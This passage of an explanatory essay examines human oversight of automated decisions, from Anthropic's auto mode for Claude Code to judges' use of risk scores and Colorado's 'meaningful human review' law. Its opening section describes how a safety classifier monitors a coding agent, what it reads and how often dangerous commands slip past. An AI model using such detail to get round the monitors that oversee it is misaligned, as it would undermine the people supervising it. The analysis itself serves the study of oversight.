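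The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it was comparing people with its own automated alternative.

That alternative, auto mode, removes most approval requests. Anthropic introduced it as an option in March with *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and in August made it the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. A separate AI classifier checks proposed actions that could do real damage. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent's rationalisations can't influence it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session,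 the user has to approve actions again.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It stopped 800 that the testers approved and allowed six that they stopped. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

Real mistakes may be harder to catch than planted ones. In the March evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions, mostly because it wrongly classified the user as having consented. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

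Many users had already stopped reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. In Baum and Laux's terms, experienced users were moving from gate to switch. The interruptions suggest that at least some were still watching, but don't show whether users stepped in before the dangerous actions.

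### More code for the next reviewer

Removing permission requests can also move work to somebody else. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Another developer normally reviews each pull request, so if reviewers' hours stay the same, they have about a fifth less time for each one.

AI-written proposals may also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites a study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review. These findings are consistent if some projects do the extra work and others don't, but neither study measures how many faults reviewers missed.

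A survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries by Rahman and colleagues helps to explain the burden. Respondents accepted AI-written code in principle, but they wanted a limited change, a reason for it that fitted the project, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. When these are missing, the reviewer has to work out what the change is for as well as whether it is correct. Rahman and colleagues call the missing work "reviewability debt". The survey records what people said they would do, so it can't show how much time this debt adds to review.

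A deployer can reduce this load without reducing the number of proposals by requiring submitters to explain and test their changes first. Many projects have started to set such conditions. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Three quarters of those policies required human involvement. Part of the burden falls on newcomers, who may not know what a project expects or have anyone to ask.

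### A model in which more review can be less safe

If a reviewer gets worse with every extra request, sending fewer cases could prevent more harm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out for a coding agent. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions proceed and sends the rest to a person. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance that they stop a dangerous action. It depends on ℓ, the number of reviews they have accumulated:

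r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their reliability starts to fall. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches the minimum, r_min, which Turan sets at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action up to the 25th review, but has only a 60% chance of stopping one at the 45th and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

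Turan applied this to 125 deliberately difficult actions and tried different thresholds for sending them to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share to send to a person | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if a person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, the safest share of actions to send to the reviewer is well below 100%, because sending too many wears the reviewer out. If the share is too low, however, dangerous actions get past the guard.

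Turan describes the finding as a modelling result, which follows from an assumed fatigue curve and not from measurements of reviewers. The curve also generously assumes that a fresh reviewer never misses anything, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session. The tasks differ, but the gap is a good reason not to use 64% as a target.

The result depends on the risk score as well as on fatigue. Even the most tired reviewer in the model stops one dangerous action in five, so an extra review always has some value. Harmless actions do damage by using up the reviewer's capacity before a dangerous one arrives. If the risk score were no better than chance, removing actions from the queue would remove dangerous ones at the same rate as harmless ones, and the safest policy would be to send everything. An office that wants to use Turan's argument therefore needs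 to know how quickly its reviewers get worse and how well its score separates safe cases from dangerous ones.

### More staff, fewer requests or a cap on intake

Hiring more reviewers is the most direct remedy for lack of time. To give all 1,000 applications 15 minutes each, the benefits office would need 250 hours of reviewing a day, which would take 42 reviewers instead of the current four. It could also use the extra staff to shorten each reviewer's sessions. But only 2% of the files each reviewer sees would contain errors, as now, so hiring does little about the problem of errors being rare.

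Giving examiners more time can save more money than it costs when errors are expensive. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if all examiners had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner, the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. They roughly calculate that savings on later lawsuits would more than cover the extra payroll. Without extra staff, longer reviews would lengthen the backlog and leave inventors uncertain of their rights for longer. Their proposal, published by The Hamilton Project (2023), therefore combines more time per application, especially for senior examiners, with limits on repeat applications and higher examination fees.

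Hiring also struggles to keep up when the amount of work grows by a percentage each year. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, defines the load on reviewers as V × L, the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs, and requires that it not exceed C, which here stands for the reviewer time available. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones the moment of overload by

ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

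At 15% growth, the same doubling of capacity would add about five years. Naito argues that extra capacity adds a limited delay, whereas slower growth lengthens all the remaining time.

The argument applies best where anyone can submit and AI makes submitting easy. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A benefits office is less exposed to such surges because only a limited number of people qualify for support, although AI could make each application longer.

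Sending fewer requests to people, as Anthropic did, saves reviewers' attention without making anyone wait, but people can no longer catch errors in the cases they don't see. Whether this is acceptable depends on what reviewers were catching before. If an automated check lets through 11% of dangerous commands and people let through 86%, the change is worthwhile, though it would make review worse for a small team that reads every command properly.

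Capping incoming work keeps each review deep. In 2026, arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, limited each person to two submissions a month. Naito proposes a more elaborate cap that estimates the reviewing load from countable features, such as the number of claims and pages, and makes submissions beyond the cap wait. Counting these features avoids having to judge the content first, which would use up the reviewing time that the cap is meant to protect. But a long application may be long for a good reason, and Naito acknowledges drawbacks for due process and timely access. In simulations with assumed figures, the scheme postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. In most runs, it lost that advantage if its effect on the load wore off within about six years.

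The benefits office can't reasonably cap applications from people who need money for rent. It could instead cap the number of refusals the AI may propose in a day and hold the rest until a reviewer is free. If the AI proposed 150 refusals a day and the staff could review 96, 1,080 people would be waiting after 20 working days, and the last of them would wait another 11 days for a decision. Some of them would be refused anyway, but others would be entitled to the money and go without it while they waited. If the number of proposed refusals doesn't fall, the office will have to hire more reviewers, spend less time on each file or let some refusals go out unread.

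## Differences between reviewers and between offices

An applicant's result may depend on which clerk reviews the file, even if every clerk in the office has the same written policy, the same AI system and 15 minutes per file. The office's catch rate doesn't show this variation because it is an average. A rate of 50% could mean that every clerk notices half the errors, or that half the clerks notice all of them and the rest notice none.

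Clerks can differ in strictness: one may override 15% of refusals of every kind and another only 5%. They can also respond to different features of a case, so each is more likely than the other to override on some files. A single clerk can also change over time, approving a refusal in September that they would have overridden in March. These differences need different remedies. For example, telling clerks to override more often won't bring two of them into agreement if they already override equally often but on different files.

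### Two clerks with the same override rate

Suppose the AI in the invented benefits office refuses 20 applications, ten because a document is missing and ten because the applicant's earnings change from week to week. Clerks A and B each read all 20 files. Clerk A thinks a missing document is a poor reason to leave somebody without rent money. Clerk B thinks the rule on documents is clear, but has often seen the AI miscalculate irregular pay.

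| Reason for the AI's refusal | Files | Overrides by clerk A | Overrides by clerk B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing document | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Irregular earnings | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Two clerks each override half of the same 20 refusals, but they disagree on at least 12 of them. If they had tossed coins, they would have disagreed on about ten. An applicant who is missing a document has an 80% chance of an override from clerk A and a 20% chance from clerk B.

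Reviewers can differ in ways that their override rates don't show. Differences in strictness do show up in those rates, but only if the office assigns files at random. A clerk who gets all the housing cases may override more because those files contain more errors. A change in how a clerk reviews over time is harder to identify, because the AI, the rules or the applicants may have changed too.

Some differences between reviewers exist before they start reviewing. In an experiment described by MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, participants' existing attitudes to AI best predicted how well they checked its suggestions. Sceptics noticed errors more reliably, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. A department that staffs its AI project with enthusiasts may therefore get weaker reviewers.

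### Kentucky's judges return to old habits

American courts provide unusually good evidence on variation, because many judges receive scores from the same tool under the same state law. Most of these tools are point-scoring checklists, much simpler than current AI systems. The judges make the decision themselves, so an override here means a departure from the tool's recommendation. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* that the vast majority of places using such tools before trial treat the recommendations as advice.

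In Kentucky, judges decide within minutes whether a defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (Camner McKay, 2025) describes the risk score the state used from March 2011. For example, a pending case added 7 points and a previous misdemeanour conviction added 2. A total of up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 or more high risk. Judges learned the risk level but not the exact score.

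In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. In the preceding months, judges had set no money bail in only 32% of such cases, which made up 90% of all cases.

According to The Intercept (2020), law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months afterward. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

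Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance would have raised Kentucky's release rate by 37 percentage points, but it rose by 4. The 4-point rise is smaller than the 13 partly because it excludes defendants who no longer had to post money but would have posted it and gone home anyway.

Statewide figures can't show whether individual judges drifted back to their earlier practice, as the decline suggests, or newer judges never took up the recommendation. Kentucky also stopped using the 2011 version of the score in July 2013, so judges in 2016 were responding to a different one. Measuring compliance only in the first six months would have made the change look much more successful than it turned out to be.

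### The same recommendation for Black and white defendants

The law made the same recommendation for every defendant with a low or moderate risk score, but white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared the change in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Across 142,089 cases, the law increased the share of decisions without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants.

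Before the reform, Black and white defendants below the high-risk level were about equally likely to avoid money bail. Afterwards, there was a gap of 9.3 percentage points between them. If the recommendation alone had decided every case, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

Albright found that most of the difference by race came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges being harder on the Black defendants who came before them. Once the analysis allowed each judge a separate response to the reform, the difference by race shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw mostly white defendants had changed their decisions more. For every extra 10 percentage points of Black defendants in a judge's caseload, the response was about 4 points smaller, compared with an average response of 15.

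In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a few, more than 30% are. If the reform helped defendants less in the counties where more of them are Black, Black defendants across the state could benefit less from it even if every judge treated all the defendants in their own courtroom alike. Checking each court separately for discrimination could miss this disparity.

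It is less clear why the judges responded differently. Albright's explanation for the overall effect is that the recommendation protected judges from some of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime, because the legislature would share it. Decisions without money bail rose by about 15 points even for people with no risk factors and only a minor charge, for whom the score gave judges no new information. Kentucky elects its judges, and this protection may have mattered less to those in racially mixed counties. But those judges may also have had more experience, or more bad outcomes among people they had released earlier.

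These estimates probably overstate the recommendation's own effect, because the law also made judges consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a revision of the same paper, adjusts for this and estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%, rather than the 50% estimated in the earlier version.

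### Virginia's judges and young defendants

In 2002, courts across Virginia began using a risk checklist when sentencing people for drug, larceny and fraud offences. The state wanted to divert the lowest-risk quarter of eligible defendants to probation or a shorter term. Stevenson and Doleac report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) that judges followed 44% of the recommendations to divert.

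The score still affected sentences. Defendants who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But when Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the tool's introduction, they found no change in the overall rate of incarceration. Judges had apparently also treated the lack of a recommendation as a signal and become harsher with defendants who didn't get one.

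There was also no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the estimate was a rise of about one percentage point. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac interpret as a sign that the judges did not find them useful.

Age explains some of the judges' departures from the tool. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more previous terms behind bars added only nine. Courts have traditionally been lenient with young offenders because they consider them less culpable, and Virginia's judges continued to be. After the tool was introduced, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, the increase was 15 percentage points.

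Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities had grown statewide, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase. Disparities did grow in the courts where the score had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more often lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

### The same mark with a different label

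Court records can't show what a judge would have done if the same advice had come from a colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of its five answers were correct, then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

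The mark of 5 was always wrong, because half of the versions had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and the others had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers chose at random whether to tell teachers that the mark came from an AI system or from a human colleague.

When the mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers' own marks differed from the correct one by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased this error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

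Teachers let a harsh mistake stand more readily when they attributed it to a machine. If benefits clerks behaved the same way, a machine's wrongful refusals would survive review more often than a colleague's, while wrongful approvals would survive equally often from either. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, they left nearly half of the three-point error uncorrected on average, despite having the answer key.

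The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, science teachers and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the estimates for some groups overlap.

The researchers attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. But teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether its mark was harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so they may partly have been justifying what they had just done. And since each teacher marked only one exercise, the experiment can't distinguish a lasting tendency to defer from a one-time lapse.

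### Is the variation useful discretion?

One could reasonably argue that reviewers should differ from the tool, and sometimes from each other, because no written policy anticipates every case. A clerk who makes an exception for an applicant who fled a violent home without a tenancy agreement is doing what the office needs a person to do. Forcing all clerks to decide alike might just lead them all to make the same mistake.

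The evidence from Virginia supports this reply up to a point. Judges were systematically lenient towards young people, and this leniency had a long-standing justification that the risk score left out. In the published version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) write that the departures suggest judges had other objectives. Someone who wants courts to concentrate on preventing crime may think those objectives mistaken, but an objective that judges share and hold steadily is not noise. However, the same freedom also allowed judges in the most responsive courts to be more lenient with high-scoring white defendants, and nobody has offered a comparable justification for that.

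The reply is weaker for Kentucky, where the benefit of the recommendation varied with the court. Local conditions could justify some of that variation. For example, judges in a county with a good system for reminding defendants of their court dates could reasonably release more of them. But this justification would need evidence that such differences existed and explained the pattern.

Clerks A and B both have reasons for their overrides. But if A is right that a missing document should not cost somebody their rent, that is also true for B's applicants. Discretion can justify different results only when the cases themselves differ, so the result shouldn't depend on who was on duty. Where the rules allow either answer, the office can choose one and write it down.

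### Giving two clerks the same file

An office can measure this variation through blind duplicate review. Two clerks receive the same file, and neither knows that the other has it or sees the other's decision. To measure how consistent each clerk is, the office also sends some files back to the same clerk a couple of months later, with the names changed to make the files harder to recognise.

Let p_A and p_B be the chances that clerks A and B override the AI on a particular file. If a clerk's two readings are independent and their habits haven't changed in between, then, averaged over the files,

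disagreement between clerks − clerks' disagreement with themselves = average of (p_A − p_B)²

Suppose two clerks disagree on 24% of the files they both review and reverse their own decisions on 10% of the files they see twice. Inconsistency within individual clerks accounts for 10 percentage points of the disagreement, and lasting differences between the two account for the other 14. If one clerk overrides 30% of all files and the other 20%, their difference in strictness contributes 0.1², or 1 point. The remaining 13 points arise because they respond differently to particular cases, which a comparison of override rates would not show.

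When a clerk rereads cases, reversals that go mostly in one direction, such as from override to approval, suggest that the clerk's habits have changed between readings, while reversals in both directions look more like chance.

With 200 duplicates and 200 repeats, sampling error could put the estimate of 14 points anywhere from about 7 to 21. At 15 minutes each, the 400 extra readings would take 100 hours, or about 7% of the office's four reviewers' time over 60 working days. The office could spare that time for an occasional measurement, but using second reviewers as a permanent safeguard would take far more.

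Two clerks may disagree on a duplicate case because one has more information. Clerk A, for example, may have telephoned the applicant and learned about an eviction notice that is not in the file. The office can test this by giving clerk B the extra fact, without A's decision, and asking again. If B now reaches the same answer as A, the extra fact probably explains the disagreement. If A gives a different answer on a second reading of the same facts, A's first answer was at least partly due to chance. If both clerks keep their answers when they have the same information, they disagree about the policy, and a manager has to settle it.

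Later outcomes can also help show whose overrides were better, but they reveal only some mistakes. As Camner McKay explains, a judge's mistake is visible only after a lenient decision, because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Rating reviewers by visible mistakes alone would therefore make the harshest ones look best.

### Consistent and wrong

Two clerks who approve everything without reading it will agree on every case they both review. High agreement is therefore a good sign only if separate evidence shows that the clerks notice errors.

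Careful reviewers can also agree on a bad standard. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, for example, professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their oversight did not reliably filter out discriminatory advice.

When reviewers accept most of what an AI recommends, the amount of discrimination depends heavily on which system the company buys. Suppose reviewers at two lenders accept 80% of their AI's recommendations, whether or not they are discriminatory. If one system makes 20 discriminatory recommendations in every 1,000 and the other makes two, about 16 get through at the first lender and fewer than two at the second. Duplicate review could still give both lenders the same consistency score, because it compares reviewers' decisions with their colleagues' decisions rather than with a fair one.

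## What the law requires of a review and how it is enforced

A lender whose reviewers all approve the same discriminatory recommendations has little reason to change unless someone outside the company can force it to. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have therefore written tests for what counts as genuine human review. Most of these tests describe the reviewer's working conditions, such as training, evidence and authority, but don't specify how many errors a reviewer should catch. Some give companies a reason to employ reviewers who catch none.

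### How a nominal reviewer can remove a duty

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

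Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the invented benefits office issued 150 automatic refusals a day, it would need a law that authorises this and protects the applicants. But if it paid a clerk to click "approve" on each refusal, at ten seconds apiece, the work would take 25 minutes a day, and the office could argue that a person made every decision and that Article 22 no longer applied. Applicants would lose their protection and get a review that catches almost nothing. An office that paid for 15 minutes of careful reading per file would get the same legal benefit at 90 times the cost.

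Europe's data protection authorities rejected this argument in joint guidelines in 2018. A company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The SCHUFA case concerned a different way around Article 22, in which one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored a loan applicant, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to explain the score would fall only on the bank, which could not explain it, and not on the agency, which could. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost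 every time. The Court of Justice did not say how lenders should be treated if they depart from the score more often.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on lawsuits that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and said that its staff had examined the cases first. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court did not, largely because it expected more proof that a real review had taken place. Uber had not shown what the staff knew or what qualified them to decide, and the court considered their part in the process little more than symbolic. In the Ola case, it applied Article 22 to automatic deductions from drivers' earnings.

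The EDPS similarly says in its 2025 guidance on human oversight that a person at the end of the process is a safeguard only if they can understand the output and intervene effectively. The Polish clerks whose managers prohibited overrides would not have met that condition. The guidance is not legally binding. The EDPS also supervises only EU institutions, so a national authority would supervise a private lender.

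Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A clerk who approves refusals without considering them would probably not count. The Act also lets organisations make many more solely automated decisions than before, provided they tell people about them and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Critics can fairly call the wider permission a loss of protection, but it also gives companies less reason to pretend that a person reviewed a decision, because they would avoid fewer duties by doing so.

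California's new rules, which apply from 1 January 2027, keep more of that incentive. They cover only tools that make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A company that meets this test for a tool does not have to give notice or offer either an opt-out or a human appeal. The test is demanding, but the company is the first to judge whether its own staff meet it, and an applicant who receives no notice is unlikely to know there is anything to dispute.

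### Laws that specify the reviewer's job

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Developers can sometimes claim an exemption for a tool that only prepares a decision, but not if it profiles people. Article 14 requires developers to build systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

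Neither article requires a person to read every output, so reviewing only some outputs can comply. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council then backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits.

Some American states have written narrower laws for health insurance. In California, since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional, not an AI tool, may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Signing refusals in 1.2 seconds each, as reportedly happened at Cigna, would be hard to defend under that wording, although Arizona sets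 no minimum time.

These insurance laws require a qualified person to decide but do little to limit pressure from that person's employer. They also mostly don't apply to Medicare Advantage, which the federal government regulates, so they would not have settled the naviHealth dispute.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* goes further than the other states' laws in defining what counts as a real review. The table compares its test with the others.

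| Law | Scope: which decisions | Depth: what the reviewer must do or have | Consequence: what the reviewer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Consider all relevant data (authorities' guidelines) | The decision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses, but not necessarily every output | Competence, training, and awareness of the system's limits and of automation bias | The output, and whether the system keeps running |
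| UK Act of 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | No detailed list in the Act | The decision, if the person contests it |
| California's automated-decision rules | Significant decisions in which a tool replaces human judgement | Interpret the output and analyse other relevant information | The decision |
| Arizona's insurance law | Refusals on medical grounds | Individual review and independent medical judgement | The refusal |
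| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Adverse decisions that a tool materially influenced, if the person asks for review | Training, primary evidence, and no defaulting to the output | The decision |

### Colorado's presumption

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado act in May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 law on AI discrimination that never took effect. It covers decisions about jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, though many insurers and health-care organisations are exempt because other rules apply to them. Unlike California, Colorado sets no minimum company size, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that the act also covers non-profit organisations.

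The act applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. A company therefore can't avoid the act just by having a person make the final choice, but it could still claim that the person ignored the score. An applicant would find that claim almost impossible to disprove, because it depends on what the recruiter was thinking.

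The legislature allowed the state's Attorney General to address this problem through presumptions, and the Attorney General adopted rules containing one on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026) explains the presumption in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the deployer looks at it before or during the decision, the state presumes that the output influenced the decision unless the deployer shows otherwise.

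A deployer can do this with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial information besides the AI's output, and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer's decision went against the output also helps. Staney quotes the employment law firm Fisher Phillips: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

The Attorney General's office changed the presumption during drafting. An August draft offered two versions, which differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut, according to the privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026). The office chose the second, which Byte Back had thought would be easier for companies to satisfy. Under the October draft, the presumption arose only if the reviewer had seen an output "consistent with the outcome".

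Business groups objected to this presumption. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confused correlation with causation. It would apply even to a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool, so careful reviewers of an accurate tool would look suspect. Crenshaw also thought companies would have less reason to pay for human review if it did not exempt them from the law.

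The point about correlation is right for a single decision. Suppose a recruiter who judges independently agrees with the tool on 85% of candidates, while one who always follows it agrees on all of them. One agreement barely distinguishes the two, but twenty in a row are more informative, because the independent recruiter would agree that many times in a row only about 4% of the time.

In the adopted version, seeing the output triggers the presumption, and a decision that departs from the output is evidence for the employer. Careful recruiters are still subject to the presumption at first, but they can rebut it by keeping records. The Chamber's concern about incentives therefore seems overstated, since a review helps a company only if it is real and the company can document it.

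The new evidence rule could, however, tempt a company to tell recruiters to reject a few top-ranked candidates so that its files show some disagreement with the score. Those overrides would be wrong, and people who deserved the job would be denied it. An investigator who only counted overrides would miss this, so the recruiters' reasons matter too.

### Two recruiters who hire the top candidate

Suppose Dana and Lee are recruiters at different Colorado companies that use the same tool to score applicants. Each looks at the scores and hires the top-ranked applicant.

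| | Dana | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 hours for 20 candidates | One hour for 200 candidates |
| Other information | Work samples and an interview with each candidate | None |
| Authority | Can choose anyone | Must choose from the top five |
| Expertise | Has done the job | Has never worked in the field |
| Recent hires who were not the tool's first choice | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The presumption applies to both decisions. Dana's company can probably rebut it because its process resembles an example in the rules. In that example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores, and has to be able to produce evidence of that review. If Dana kept no notes, the company might be no better able to prove its case than Lee's company.

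Lee's company has almost no chance. With 18 seconds per candidate and nothing to read except the ranking, Lee could not have formed an independent view, and would not have had the authority to act on one. The rules give a similar example of a manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

If Dana's company succeeds, the tool did not materially influence that decision, and the company owes the rejected candidates no disclosure or second review under the act. Lee's company owes its own rejected candidates both. But neither company can be certain in advance what it owes, and Dana's may well decide that sending the notices is cheaper than arguing about them later.

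The data analysts in the Anthropic trial would have met most of Colorado's criteria, yet they usually followed the agent's preference. Meeting the criteria is therefore weak rebuttal evidence, because it can show that a recruiter had the chance to judge independently but not that the recruiter did so. A company could offer better evidence by having Dana record a provisional choice before opening the scores.

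The act also does not cover tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review, because they do not count as automated decision-making technology. This exemption spares businesses from applying the act to every office tool, but it also excludes summaries that omit something important. If an AI summary left out the main qualification of Dana's best candidate, the omission might decide the outcome, but no score would have influenced the decision and no presumption would arise.

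### The right to a second review

Candidates whom Lee's company rejects can ask for "meaningful human review", which the act defines in unusual detail. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence available. They must also have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output, and they must not default to that output.

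According to Staney, the company must confirm a request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in the review. This ban prevents the company from giving the reviewer a new AI summary that repeats the original mistake. It doesn't remove the influence of the original score, because a reviewer who has to understand the main factors behind the score will usually know what it was.

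The right is limited in practice because the act requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which companies can dispute, and because the process can be slow. A company has 30 days after a rejection to send the disclosure that explains the tool's role and the candidate's rights. If the company takes all 30 days, the candidate replies the same day and the review takes the full 45 days, the answer comes 75 days after the rejection. The act does not require the company to keep the job open, so by the time a reviewer finds that the candidate deserved it, someone else could have been doing it for two months. A wrongly refused tenant would face the same problem, but a bank can more easily reverse a loan refusal.

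Review on request also misses everyone who doesn't ask. Medicare Advantage patients appealed 11.5% of refusals in 2024. If Lee's 199 rejected candidates asked for review at the same rate, there would be about 23 requests. At half an hour each, those reviews would take more than 11 hours, compared with the one hour Lee spent on the original decision. To avoid that work, the company might review candidates properly the first time, or it might make the request form hard to find, even though the act requires a clear explanation of how to use these rights.

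The disclosure could help candidates decide whether to request a review. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required companies to describe human reviewers' role as well as the tool's. In one example, an employer explains that the automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. A candidate who learned that no person had interviewed the candidates would have a good reason to request a review.

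### Who can enforce the rules

Only Colorado's Attorney General can enforce these duties, and the act gives individuals no new right to sue. A rejected candidate can still sue under existing discrimination law, but can't sue Lee's company under this act for a worthless review. In Europe, by contrast, a refused borrower and a group of drivers brought the cases that led to the SCHUFA and Amsterdam rulings.

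The legislature gave the Attorney General's department $46,190 for its work on the law in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming that it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time post, or about two days a week of one person's time. The law covers large parts of the state's economy, so the department is unlikely to inspect many companies' hiring notes, even if it also uses its existing staff.

If a violation seems curable, the Attorney General must notify the company and give it 60 days to fix the violation before taking it to court. Companies that knowingly or repeatedly break the law can lose this grace period, and the provision expires in 2030. A company might cure a violation by giving Lee more time and evidence for future decisions, which would not help the candidates who had already lost the job. From 2028, the department must report each year how many actions it has brought and how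 many cure periods it has offered.

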